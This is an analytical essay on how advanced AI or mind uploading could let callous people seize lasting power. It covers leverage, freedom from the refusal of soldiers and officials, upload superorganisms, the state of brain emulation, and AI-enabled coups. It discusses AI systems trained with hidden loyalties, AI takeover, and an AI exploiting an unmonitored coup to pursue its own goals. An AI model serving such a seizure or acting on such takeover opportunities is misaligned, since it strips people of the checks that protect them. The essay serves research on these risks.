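# Misuse by malicious actors as a route to concentrated power from advanced AI and mind upload

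## The argument, its five steps and its origins

Misuse by malicious actors is one of several ways advanced AI could concentrate power. The argument is that a person who controlled the first AI able to do what humans can do, or who became the first human mind to run as software, would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Callous and selfish people want such an advantage more than most people do, and may be better at getting it. The technology would then free them from the soldiers, officials and voters who restrain rulers today, and they would use it to dominate everyone else, possibly forever.

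### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, at human level or above. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, contrast it with "narrow" AI, which reaches that level only in particular domains such as chess or arithmetic. A mind far above human level is usually called a superintelligence.

Mind upload, also called whole brain emulation, is the hypothetical copying of a particular person's brain into software that thinks and acts as that person would. Engineers would scan the brain's structure in enough detail to reproduce its workings on a computer, and the resulting software person is called an upload. Writers on this subject tend to discuss AGI and uploading together because either would yield a human-level mind that runs as software, which is easy to copy and speed up. But whereas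 a person controls an AGI by giving it orders, an upload is itself the person, so the software would have any cruelty or vanity that the original brain had.

Psychologists give "callous" a more exact meaning through four dark traits, which Althaus and Baumann (2020) use in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, without regard for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt. Psychologists call these three the dark triad, and the dark tetrad once they add sadism, which is pleasure in other people's pain. The traits tend to occur together, and each is a matter of degree. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy a rival's embarrassment, but very few would kill old friends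 to secure their position or enjoy watching torture. From here on, a malicious actor is someone with strongly elevated dark traits who would harm or subjugate others for personal ends.

Power concentration means that one person or a small group holds largely unchecked power over everyone else, whatever their motives and however they gained it. A conqueror could bring it about, as could a popular government or a company that nobody managed to compete with.

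### Five steps

The argument breaks down into five premises.

1. Leverage. The technology gives its first controllers great power relative to everyone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention several channels, including a growing transfer of wealth to the owners of AGI, advanced weapons, and AI-made plans for political takeovers.
2. Access by the callous. People with strong dark traits are more likely than others to want control of the technology and to get it. Althaus and Baumann's reasons are that these traits, Machiavellianism and narcissism above all, often bring an obsession with power or fame, and that they may also help a person to climb.
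3. Freedom from checks. A ruler today needs other people to fight, govern and produce, and those people can refuse. AI systems, or copies of an upload, could do the work instead.
4. Harmful use. The controllers would use their position to subjugate everyone else.
5. Permanence. The new order could become practically impossible to reverse, a condition known as lock-in. An uploaded dictator, for one thing, would not die of old age.

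The argument requires leverage, because without it the first controllers in particular would pose no special danger, and it requires harmful use, because without it there would be no domination. It also requires some form of freedom from checks, although technology need not be the whole cause of that freedom. The dictators of the twentieth century subjugated entire countries while still depending on generals and party officials. For access, the argument requires only that *some* callous person gain control. Most of the psychological research addresses the stronger claim that callous people are more likely than others to gain control. The danger is greater if that claim is true, but even if it is false, one unlucky appointment or successful theft would be enough to put a callous person in control.

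Permanence affects only how bad the outcome would be, but it makes a very large difference. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style regime that ruled the whole world for a decade would be horrible, but it would not meet this definition, because humanity could eventually recover. Anyone who ranks concentrated power alongside extinction is therefore assuming that it would be permanent, whether or not they defend that assumption at length.

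Of the five steps, only access is a claim about character. Leverage, freedom from checks and permanence concern what the technology can do, so they would hold for any controller. Harmful use does not require unusual dark traits either, since people without them have subjugated others out of fear, ideology or a belief that they knew best. In Bostrom's example, a repressive world government is based on mistaken religious or ethical convictions. Character may still change the odds, and *Risks from malevolent actors*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, argues that malevolent people appear more likely than average to reach powerful positions and, once there, are much more likely to do major harm.

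A little arithmetic shows how these parts fit together. Let L be the chance that the technology gives decisive leverage, and F the chance that the usual checks then fail. Let p be the chance that the person in control is callous, *a* the chance that a callous controller would choose to dominate, and *b* the chance that anyone else in the same position would. Assuming that F is the same whoever is in control, the overall risk is

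R = L × F × [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

If p is 10%, *a* is 80% and *b* is 20%, to use invented numbers, the bracket comes to 0.08 + 0.18, or 26%. Callous people are four times as dangerous as others in this example, but more than two thirds of the risk comes from controllers who are not callous, because there are more of them. Perfect screening would reduce the bracket to 20%. If *b* were 1% instead, the bracket would be about 9%, and nearly all of it would come from callous people. The result therefore depends heavily on *b*, which describes how fairly ordinary people behave with extraordinary power, and a study showing that psychopaths are common in boardrooms does not measure that.

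### Where the idea came from

People feared that a small group could seize the future through software minds before they feared that the group would be psychopaths. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, described an upload version and an AI version in 2002, in a catalogue of ways humanity could lose its future. In one entry, an "egoistical" upload outgrows everybody else and prevents them from uploading. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, so the world comes to reflect the group's peculiar values. Egoism or stubborn conviction is enough for either scenario, and Bostrom does not discuss the psychology of dark traits.

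Eight years later, Shulman (2010) added in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copies of a single upload could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force. Shulman thought this could serve good ends as well as terrible ones, and suggested careful selection and testing to make sure early uploads were benevolent.

In their 2015 survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted that AGI might give overwhelming power to the groups controlling it, but they wrote mostly about AGI that behaves in ways its owners never intended. They also considered uploading a research team and running it much faster than everyone else, and warned that such a team would have to be "extremely reliable and trustworthy".

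In 2020, Althaus and Baumann made character central to the argument. They asked readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with AGI and mind uploading, and proposed screening the first upload candidates for dark traits. They described the link between malevolent leaders and broader risk factors, such as war and extremism, as fairly weakly supported, and said they were only somewhat confident in it. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats their essay as the main statement of the problem, but says that the problem's size is unclear and that very little work on it exists.

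Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) gave the most compact version of the argument in a psychology journal article, *The dark path to eternal life*. They wrote that a psychopathic or otherwise antisocial person might aspire to be the first to create an AGI, or the first to upload and develop superhuman abilities. They then surveyed 1,007 people about their attitudes to uploading. They credit Sotala and Yampolskiy, among others, with predicting that psychopathic people would take an interest in uploading. This reading is generous, because Sotala and Yampolskiy's section on uploading makes the more modest point that whoever went first would need to be trustworthy. That is a reason to choose the person carefully, but it doesn't predict who would volunteer.

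*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) moved attention from personality back to the means of seizing power: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest models. A would-be dictator with a normal personality could use all of these. The chronology therefore contains two arguments that later writers often treat as one: that the technology would let a few people rule everyone, and that those few would probably be the wrong people.

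### Rulers, terrorists and runaway machines

A would-be ruler poses a different problem from a terrorist, and Bostrom's catalogue puts them in separate categories. Someone who kills everyone by releasing self-replicating nanobots (microscopic robots) or an engineered virus causes what Bostrom calls a "bang", or sudden extinction. The dominating upload is among the "shrieks", futures in which an advanced civilisation does arise but realises only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. A destroyer's weapon has to work only once, whereas a ruler must gain and keep a lead over all rivals and still have a world left to rule.

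Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted people can help protect against a lone attacker, but it can also increase the risk that someone uses AI to become a ruler, since that person would probably be one of those few. An estimate of "misuse risk" that combines the two dangers is therefore hard to act on.

AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power against the wishes of all humans, is another distinct risk. In Bostrom's illustration, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked, an outcome nobody wanted. A human ruler, by contrast, needs an AI that does what it is told. In Althaus and Baumann's worst case, the dictator's AGI is "aligned", meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its controller intends. Better alignment would therefore make AI takeover less likely but would not, by itself,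 stop a tyrant.

The two dangers can still reinforce each other. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to take more risks, so a project run by such people would be more likely to ignore warning signs and produce an AI that nobody controls. A contributor to the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power, and cannot easily have humans monitor it at the same time. This would give an AI with its own goals an excellent opportunity to act on them.

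### Accident, misuse and structure

Until the end of the 2010s, analysts commonly sorted the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from a person who uses AI unethically, most clearly when the motive is malicious. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this scheme covers only the last step in the chain of causes that leads to harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act, and how these in turn shape the technology.

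Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped cause a war that many of those governments regarded as defensive. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. A later example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although the crash at first looked like a failure of machine vision. Engineers had switched off emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

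Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest asking whether the risk would have changed much if one agent had behaved differently. If so, the accident or misuse perspective fits; if not, the cause is structural. Applied to power concentration, the test is whether putting a different person in charge would have changed the outcome. The problem was misuse if a decent person in the same position would have left everyone else free, but it was the position itself if almost anyone in it would have ended up dominating others. This is the gap between *a* and *b* in the arithmetic above.

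Two rival accounts explain concentrated power without relying on malice. In structural concentration, automation, competition and incentives gather power in few hands without anyone intending domination. In institutional concentration, a company, government or office gains power by lawful or customary means, whatever the character of the people who hold it. The malicious-actor argument is itself partly structural, because the callous person exploits a situation that offers leverage and freedom from checks, and it is fair to ask who created that situation.

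The boundary between accident and misuse is not sharp. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one contributor placed negligence between the two, since a negligent person intends no harm but still deserves blame. A reckless leader who rushes an unsafe AGI into service would belong there. The EA Forum's topic page treats malevolence as a risk factor, something that makes many disasters more likely, rather than as a distinct kind of risk. That seems the better description of what dark traits do in general, but "misuse" is accurate enough for the narrower scenario of a deliberate seizure of power.

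### What could count as evidence

The case for leverage rests for now on theoretical models of how fast a software mind could improve or multiply, and how large a lead its owner would gain before others caught up. Today's gaps between AI developers are suggestive, but they don't test these models.

Whether callous people would gain access to these technologies is a question for personality psychology. Surveys can show whether people with dark traits like the idea of the technologies, and studies of executives and politicians can show whether such people are unusually common in top positions. Neither method involves observing anyone take control of an AGI, and approving of uploading in a questionnaire is weak evidence that someone would be among the first to be uploaded.

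The most direct evidence about freedom from checks comes from experiments on AI systems. Researchers can test whether a model refuses an illegal order, or whether someone can train a hidden loyalty into it. They also need the history of coups and dictatorships to judge how much rulers' dependence on other people has restrained them.

The evidence on harmful use comes from the conduct of past rulers and from how people have already used AI. Both are hard to use as evidence about character, because knowing a leader's crimes affects every later judgement of that leader's personality. There is no comparable evidence on whether such power would be permanent. The closest substitute is to examine what ended earlier tyrannies, such as the ruler's death, a revolt or a foreign army, and ask whether AGI or uploading would remove each of these threats.

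## How an uploaded person could come to dominate

Nobody has uploaded a person, so the case that an upload could come to rule everyone else rests on theory. It starts from the fact that software is easy to speed up and copy, which is why uploads might become very powerful, according to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* Speed favours domination by a single mind that gets far ahead of everyone, while copying could let one person staff an entire state.

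### A single mind that gets ahead

Bostrom describes a "take-over by a transcending upload" in a world where uploads arrive before human-level AI. An uploaded mind is easier to enhance than a biological brain, because engineers (or the upload) can run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its design. Beyond a certain point the upload is clever enough to improve itself further, and each improved version is better at finding the next improvement. If this happens suddenly, one upload becomes superhuman while everyone else stays at roughly human level. It could then invent new technologies quickly, and it might be able to stop anyone else from uploading if it was determined to.

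A lead normally shrinks as rivals catch up, and other people would presumably want to upload as soon as they saw that it worked. By preventing them from doing so, the first uploaded person would turn a temporary lead into a monopoly.

A head start also gives a fast upload much more time to think than the calendar shows. If the upload runs at *s* times human speed and its lead lasts *t* years, it has *s* × *t* subjective years to think before anyone else can do the same. At 1,000 times human speed, a six-month lead gives it 500 years.

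This figure overstates the advantage, because nothing outside the computer speeds up. To an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, waiting ten seconds for a person's answer would feel like nearly three hours, and a week-long laboratory test would feel like 19 years. The upload would gain most in work it could do entirely on a computer, such as writing software, breaking into other systems or planning a campaign. It would gain much less in work that requires factories or experiments, including the nanotechnology that Bostrom mentions. The upload would also be one person living through those 500 years mostly alone, and nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane or keep the same goals for that long.

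It is doubtful whether hardware could run a brain that fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay that a human wrote with considerable help from an AI model, works through the numbers for a fairly detailed simulation. The simulation has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so at normal human speed each step can take 100 microseconds. All the processors must finish one step before any of them can begin the next. The essay assumes about 20,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, because it takes roughly that many to hold the state of all the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) in memory. Each chip would need about 11 microseconds of calculation per step. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves the chips time to exchange signals. At ten times, it lasts 10 microseconds,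 and the chips cannot finish the calculation. Extra chips would shorten the calculation, but at about 100 times human speed a single message across the network would use up the whole step. At 1,000 times, a step would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres.

At five times human speed, a six-month lead gives an uploaded person two and a half years of thinking time. That would help a research team, but it is hardly enough to outgrow humanity. The fivefold speed is a rough estimate that assumes something like today's chips and a simulation that follows the brain's biology closely. Specialized hardware might run the mind faster. So might a compressed version that left out most of the biology, since one estimate puts the computing power needed to match what the brain does at roughly a thousandth of what the detailed simulation takes. But it is unclear whether a compressed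 mind would still think like the original person after months or years, which would presumably matter to someone who uploads in order to rule.

Bostrom's feedback loop also requires a brain that is easy to improve, and Sotala and Yampolskiy give reasons to doubt that human brains are. An upload could test simulated drugs or changes to its code on copies of itself, and restore the copies if something went wrong. But human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, and there may be no workable set of changes that would drastically improve one. Engineers who write an AGI from scratch, by contrast, have to make it easy to modify to keep the project manageable. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that uploads could compete with AGI only by becoming radically non-human. A would-be ruler might well hesitate to change that much, because any drastic change to a mind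 could remove its original ambition.

### One person as an entire state

Shulman's mechanism requires a mind whose copies are willing to give up their individual lives for a shared aim, but that mind doesn't have to be cleverer than ours. Shulman calls a group of such copies a superorganism.

The procedure begins with a saved state, a stored snapshot of an upload at one moment. All copies started from one snapshot begin with the same skills, motives and loyalties, so testing a few reveals a lot about the rest. Testers could put copies through exhaustive psychological examinations and staged situations while observing the software directly. Once satisfied, they could start as many copies as the hardware allowed and employ them as soldiers, officials and police. Experience might gradually change a copy's loyalties, so the operators would delete each one after a short period of work and start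 a fresh copy from the same snapshot. Shulman imagines as many as one such copy for every other resident of a country. A ruler with this staff would not have to wonder what the generals were really thinking or depend on the goodwill of human supporters.

Shulman argues that some people already hold views that would let them accept being deleted after a day's work. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for a country. Competition would then favour such people, because copying and deleting workers freely is very productive. An employer could save a worker's state at a moment of peak alertness and start a copy from it for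 each short task, so that no copy worked while tired. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over. A country that allowed it might quickly outgrow any country that didn't, since economies run by uploads might double in size every few weeks or faster.

None of this suits a callous person very well. A thousand copies of a narcissist would share a personality, but each would want to rule. Shulman sees a partial solution. A person who cares only about their own future copies would still want those copies to care about each other, and could experiment with training until they did. A tyrant would find it simpler to remain a single person and fill the army with copies of somebody dutiful. The dangerous upload would then be obedient and have no dark traits, so screening candidates for malevolence would not catch it.

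Shulman uses a contest between two powers to show how a willingness to die in large numbers could affect international politics. Each power has weapons that would completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. If the attackers are ordinary individuals, each faces a 90% chance of death, which should deter them. If they are a superorganism, the survivors can build new hardware and refill it with copies. The loss is then no worse to them than the deletions of an ordinary working day, so they would not feel the fear that nuclear deterrence depends on.

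Shulman's example is a little too convenient. The winners rebuild with the spoils of war, even though their attack was supposed to have destroyed the other side completely. The example also describes a society in which everyone is indifferent to death. A selfish ruler with a superorganism for an army would still fear death, unless they considered a backup copy in a distant bunker good enough.

The same incorruptible police force could maintain a police state or serve the better ends that Shulman had in mind, such as enforcing a liberal democratic constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, depending on who chooses the snapshot and writes the orders. It could also solve the problem that arms treaty inspectors may be spies. Two suspicious countries could form joint inspection teams from copies of each side's trusted uploads. The teams would be limited to short, public messages to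 prevent hidden codes, and the operators would regularly return the inspectors to their saved states so that they forgot any secrets they had seen. Each country could then admit the inspectors without giving away anything useful for an attack.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and author of a book about a society of uploads, replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. His main objection is that shared values have rarely held large groups together. The parts of a single brain share values closely, and members of a small team often do, but members of a nation or species do so much less. If sharing values were as easy and useful as Shulman suggests, evolution and competition between firms should have produced more of it on large scales.

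Hanson also thinks Shulman underestimates the drawbacks of keeping copies' values the same. Shulman seems to picture a mind's values as a small file that can be stored and copied separately. In a real mind, values may be mixed up with skills and habits, so copies that adapt to different work may also come to want different things. Resetting the copies would prevent this, but it would also erase what they had learned. A copy that has spent a year as an engineer could not easily merge with one that has spent it as a diplomat, and a single generalist would probably be worse at each job than a specialist.

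Hanson thinks most of the benefits are available through property rights, contracts and trade anyway. An upload could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay its way, without being devoted to a collective. Hanson concedes that many workers in the same trade would be copies of one well-trained person, and that they would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. This might make organisations larger than they are today, but Hanson sees no reason to expect one that covers all of civilisation.

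These points count strongly against the idea that superorganisms would win an open competition and so take over the world, but less against a tyrant who already has a monopoly of force. A secret police force whose memories were erased every week would be poor at long investigations, but it may not need to be efficient if nobody else has an army. Hanson's examples of failed value sharing also come from groups of different people, or of organisms with different histories, and nobody has ever been able to restore disloyal soldiers to an earlier mental state.

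Hardware is a more immediate obstacle. If each copy takes 20,000 H100-equivalent chips, policing a country of ten million people with one copy per resident would require 200 billion chips. The essay on the AI transition puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 uploads if the chips were used for nothing else. Shulman wrote of copying a saved state billions of times. Running that many copies would require either far cheaper computing than exists today or uploads that need far fewer chips.

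### The power of whoever holds the machines

An upload needs a computer to survive, so Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, treat the balance of power in a world of uploads as largely a question of computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processing power, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processing power is easy to steal.

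Theft of computing power would matter so much in a society of uploads because the thief could run people on it. A criminal who takes over a million ordinary computers today can send spam or demand ransoms. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an attacker who seized the hardware running an upload could immediately replace that person with a mind loyal to the attacker. If the attacker had also stolen enough personal information, the replacement could impersonate the victim unnoticed. A single flaw in widely used software might expose a large part of the population at once. An attacker with one good exploit and a mind to copy would need neither Bostrom's runaway intelligence nor a lead of several months.

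Eckersley and Sandberg argue that whether open research makes emulation safer depends on whether computers can be kept secure. If they can, publishing the methods and software lets many groups create uploads at about the same time, so no single project gets the monopoly that Bostrom's scenario requires. If computers are hopelessly insecure, publication gives every thief the means to turn stolen machines into a private army, and secrecy may be the lesser evil. They tentatively favour openness because they see some reasons to think security is achievable. Secrecy protects against malicious outsiders, but it also concentrates power in whoever runs the secret project.

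They also argue that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. People would have time to react if one upload needed a whole data centre and could barely keep up with a human. But if uploading arrives once fast chips are abundant, the first group to use it could start thousands of uploads in the first week. By this reasoning, the large build-up of AI hardware since 2014 has made a late arrival of uploading more dangerous.

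Uploads can also be victims, because they depend on hardware. The owner of the machine can pause an upload, confine it, copy it without its consent, and restart it from an earlier state if it refuses to work. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson says uploads would need enforceable property rights partly because copies of other uploads might enslave them. Some methods that make a superorganism productive are appalling without the subject's consent. Shulman describes changing the software of many copies in search of improvements, and expects most of these experiments to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Whether any of this would involve real suffering depends on whether an emulated brain is conscious, which nobody can yet establish. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a news report on an article by Sandberg, presents this as a serious ethical problem for research on both animal and human emulations.

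The same vulnerability makes an uploaded dictator less plausible. The first upload would run on hardware that other people own, power and repair, at a cost of around $40,000 an hour on the essay's figures. Escape would be hard because the essay estimates that the state of the synapses alone takes up 3 to 5 petabytes, and sending 4 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about five weeks. The upload would also need another cluster of thousands of chips whose owner did not object. An ambitious person would therefore have to control the data centre before uploading, and somebody trustworthy would have to guard it afterwards. Anyone who obtained the file would also have the ruler's memories and could question copies about passwords and plans without limit.

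### What researchers have emulated by late 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original system, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out. An emulation would have the memory, or would know that it didn't. The difference matters here because an imitation of a dictator would not give the dictator a longer life or a faster mind.

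Emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, and knowledge of how the neurons behave. To make the map, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one to the next. AI now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Computer models now reproduce some of the worm's basic movements in a simulated body. The most advanced of these, BAAIWorm, cannot learn and does not represent any individual worm. Researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues found no species in which anyone had recorded 90% of the brain's neurons simultaneously with single-cell resolution, so modellers have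 little data to check their work against.

Fruit flies are the most complex animals with complete connectomes. A 2024 map covers an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, which maps 166,691 neurons in a male's brain and nerve cord. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, by MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the male map as the largest brain map to date.

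A separate map of the fly's nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, showed that local circuits in the relevant body parts control many of the fly's behaviours, with no central hub in the brain directing them (Scientific Frontline, *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped*, 2026). If the human body plays a similar role, a scan of the brain alone might miss part of what makes a person function.

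The boldest claim about a working emulation came from the startup Eon Systems, which announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined an existing model of about 140,000 neurons with an existing virtual body. Simulated taste and touch activate the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the network. The program reads a handful of output neurons every 15 milliseconds to determine whether the fly turns, walks, grooms or eats.

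Much of the behaviour comes from outside the simulated brain. Separate controllers, which other researchers trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body, and used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. The visual system runs, but has so little effect on the fly's actions that Eon calls it somewhat "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The company says the result does not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

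The underlying brain model is real science, within narrow limits. The connectome provides data on which neurons connect and at how many points. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that everything else in the model is a prediction or an assumption. For example, the model gives all neurons the same firing threshold because nobody can measure it for each cell. When researchers stimulated sugar-sensing neurons in the model, activity reached the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, as it should. They then tested the model's predictions on living flies by using light to switch on particular neurons. Some predictions held up and others failed.

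After the release of the male fly connectome, hobbyists connected it to video games, and videos of flies playing Doom and Beat Saber spread online. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code behind the demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most projects with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had learned a single track and made little use of what it could see.

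Mammal brains are still far from fully mapped. In late 2025, the largest detailed map of mouse brain covered one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and that human proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. AI has been cutting the cost of proofreading quickly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards a projected $1 by 2030, but its budget threshold for a human connectome is still $100 billion.

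For humans, the largest comparable sample is also about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 500,000 times as many as the male fly map. In 2024 a team simulated 86 billion highly simplified neurons on 14,000 processors, at about 1/120 of real speed, but the simulation tested computing capacity and did not use the wiring of any person's brain.

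Even a perfect map would not solve the problem of learning. Current models keep synapse strengths fixed, so they cannot form new memories. The essay on the AI transition argues that such a mind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. To last longer, it would need accurate rules for how synapses change over hours and days, and these depend on chemistry that researchers understand poorly. Small errors could affect the person as long-term drug use does, leaving them recognisable but altering their mood, learning and personality. Such errors are a much bigger problem for Bostrom's upload, which has to remain itself through centuries of thought, than for Shulman's short-lived copies, which return to a saved state before the errors build up.

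### If AGI comes first

In Bostrom's scenario, uploads arrive before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. A summary of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports that the earliest expert forecast for emulating a human brain is the mid-2040s, and that the forecasts mostly concern a few seconds of activity. The summary also predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

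Sotala and Yampolskiy report two opposing analogies for whether it is easier to copy a brain or to design an AI from scratch. It was much easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than it would be to enlarge a bird until it could carry passengers. But someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Copying is easier only if the copyist can see all the parts and put them in the right places, which neuroscientists cannot yet do for a mouse brain. Meanwhile, AI developers have made rapid progress without copying a brain.

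Work on uploading may help AGI arrive first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that anyone working toward a complete emulation must produce partial ones first, and that AI developers could learn from these. For instance, a breakthrough in understanding how the cortex learns would be useful for building AI long before anyone had finished scanning a person.

AGI would then speed up the remaining work on uploading, but intelligence alone cannot speed up some of the physical steps. Neurons grown in a laboratory take months to mature, and technicians would have to prepare and scan at least one mouse before they scanned a human. The scan destroys the brain, so a mistake would kill the volunteer without producing an upload. The essay's estimate is about six months if everything goes right the first time, and more realistically over a year. The work would also take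 billions of dollars, thousands of microscopes and a large share of somebody's AI capacity.

By then the owner of the AGI would already have most of what uploading was meant to provide. By the essay's estimates, an hour of an upload's work costs 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a skilled professional's. The 20,000 chips that run one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A ruler who wanted many identical, obedient minds that never tire would therefore use AI. If better chips or simulations that need less computation made uploads fast and cheap, the same improvements would probably help AI systems at least as much.

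Uploading could still be useful to someone in that position. A ruler might want to escape death, or might trust copies of an old friend to monitor AI systems whose loyalty was uncertain. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that uploads created before AGI would have an easier time controlling it, at least for a while. But the essay points out that people can read an AI model's inner workings more easily than a brain's, and can test the model more thoroughly, so it is far from obvious that an emulated friend would be more reliable.

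Uploading could still come before AGI if governments agreed to stop developing AGI but allowed work on uploading to continue. The essay puts the chance that such a pause holds and uploads are useful at about 1%. In that case, Bostrom's scenario and the question of who is uploaded first would deserve attention again. It is more likely that AGI comes first, and that the person who controls it decides who gets uploaded, on whose machines and at what speed. A callous person who wanted to be the first upload would then need the controller's permission, unless they were already the controller.

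## How AI could free a ruler from needing other people

Whoever controls the first AGI still has to turn that control into power over people. Until now, gaining such power has always required the help of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse.

A refusal can hurt a ruler even if the order is still carried out. *AI-enabled coups* mentions the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry helped start the impeachment inquiry that ended Nixon's presidency. An obedient AI system in the attorney general's place would have dismissed the prosecutor without any resignations.

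### A model of refusal

Suppose a plot needs *n* helpers. Each of them refuses with probability *q*, they decide independently, and one refusal is enough to stop the plot. The chance that nobody refuses is then

P = (1 − q)ⁿ.

If *q* is 5%, a plotter who needs 100 helpers has about a 0.6% chance of getting them all. With five helpers the chance is about 77%, and it drops below 50% once 14 are needed. In this model, AI makes seizing power easier because it reduces *n*, even if the people still needed are as principled as before.

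The model leaves out that a plotter can often replace someone who refuses, as Nixon did, and that people in a real coup don't decide independently. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups, to explain why they don't. Soldiers rarely want to fight their own comrades, so in a crisis most of them want to be on the winning side, and each tries to guess what the others will do. This is why plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Another tactic is to call the senior commanders together, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence for agreement.

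If 100 officers will each obey the plotter when they expect most of the others to, there are two stable outcomes. Either all of them obey the government, or all of them obey the plotter, even if 90 privately wish the coup had failed. The figure of 0.6% means little here, because the result depends on what the officers expect of one another. A very small force can be enough to change those expectations. *AI-enabled coups* reports that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Similarly, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

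A ruler needs other people's help to govern as well as to seize power. Davidson describes an earlier case in Ghana in which the officers who had seized power eventually handed it back, because discontent was widespread and they couldn't run the country without the rest of society. AI that could do the work of officials and employees would remove this second check as well as the first.

Unlike human soldiers, AI soldiers that are copies of one system will probably all respond to the same order in the same way, as would copies of one upload. If there is a 5% chance that the system refuses, the chance that no copy refuses is about 95%, whether there are five copies or a million. A leader plotting a coup with good AI advisers might also learn beforehand how the army's machines would behave, without asking any human. Asking a general about joining is dangerous because the general may report the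 conversation.

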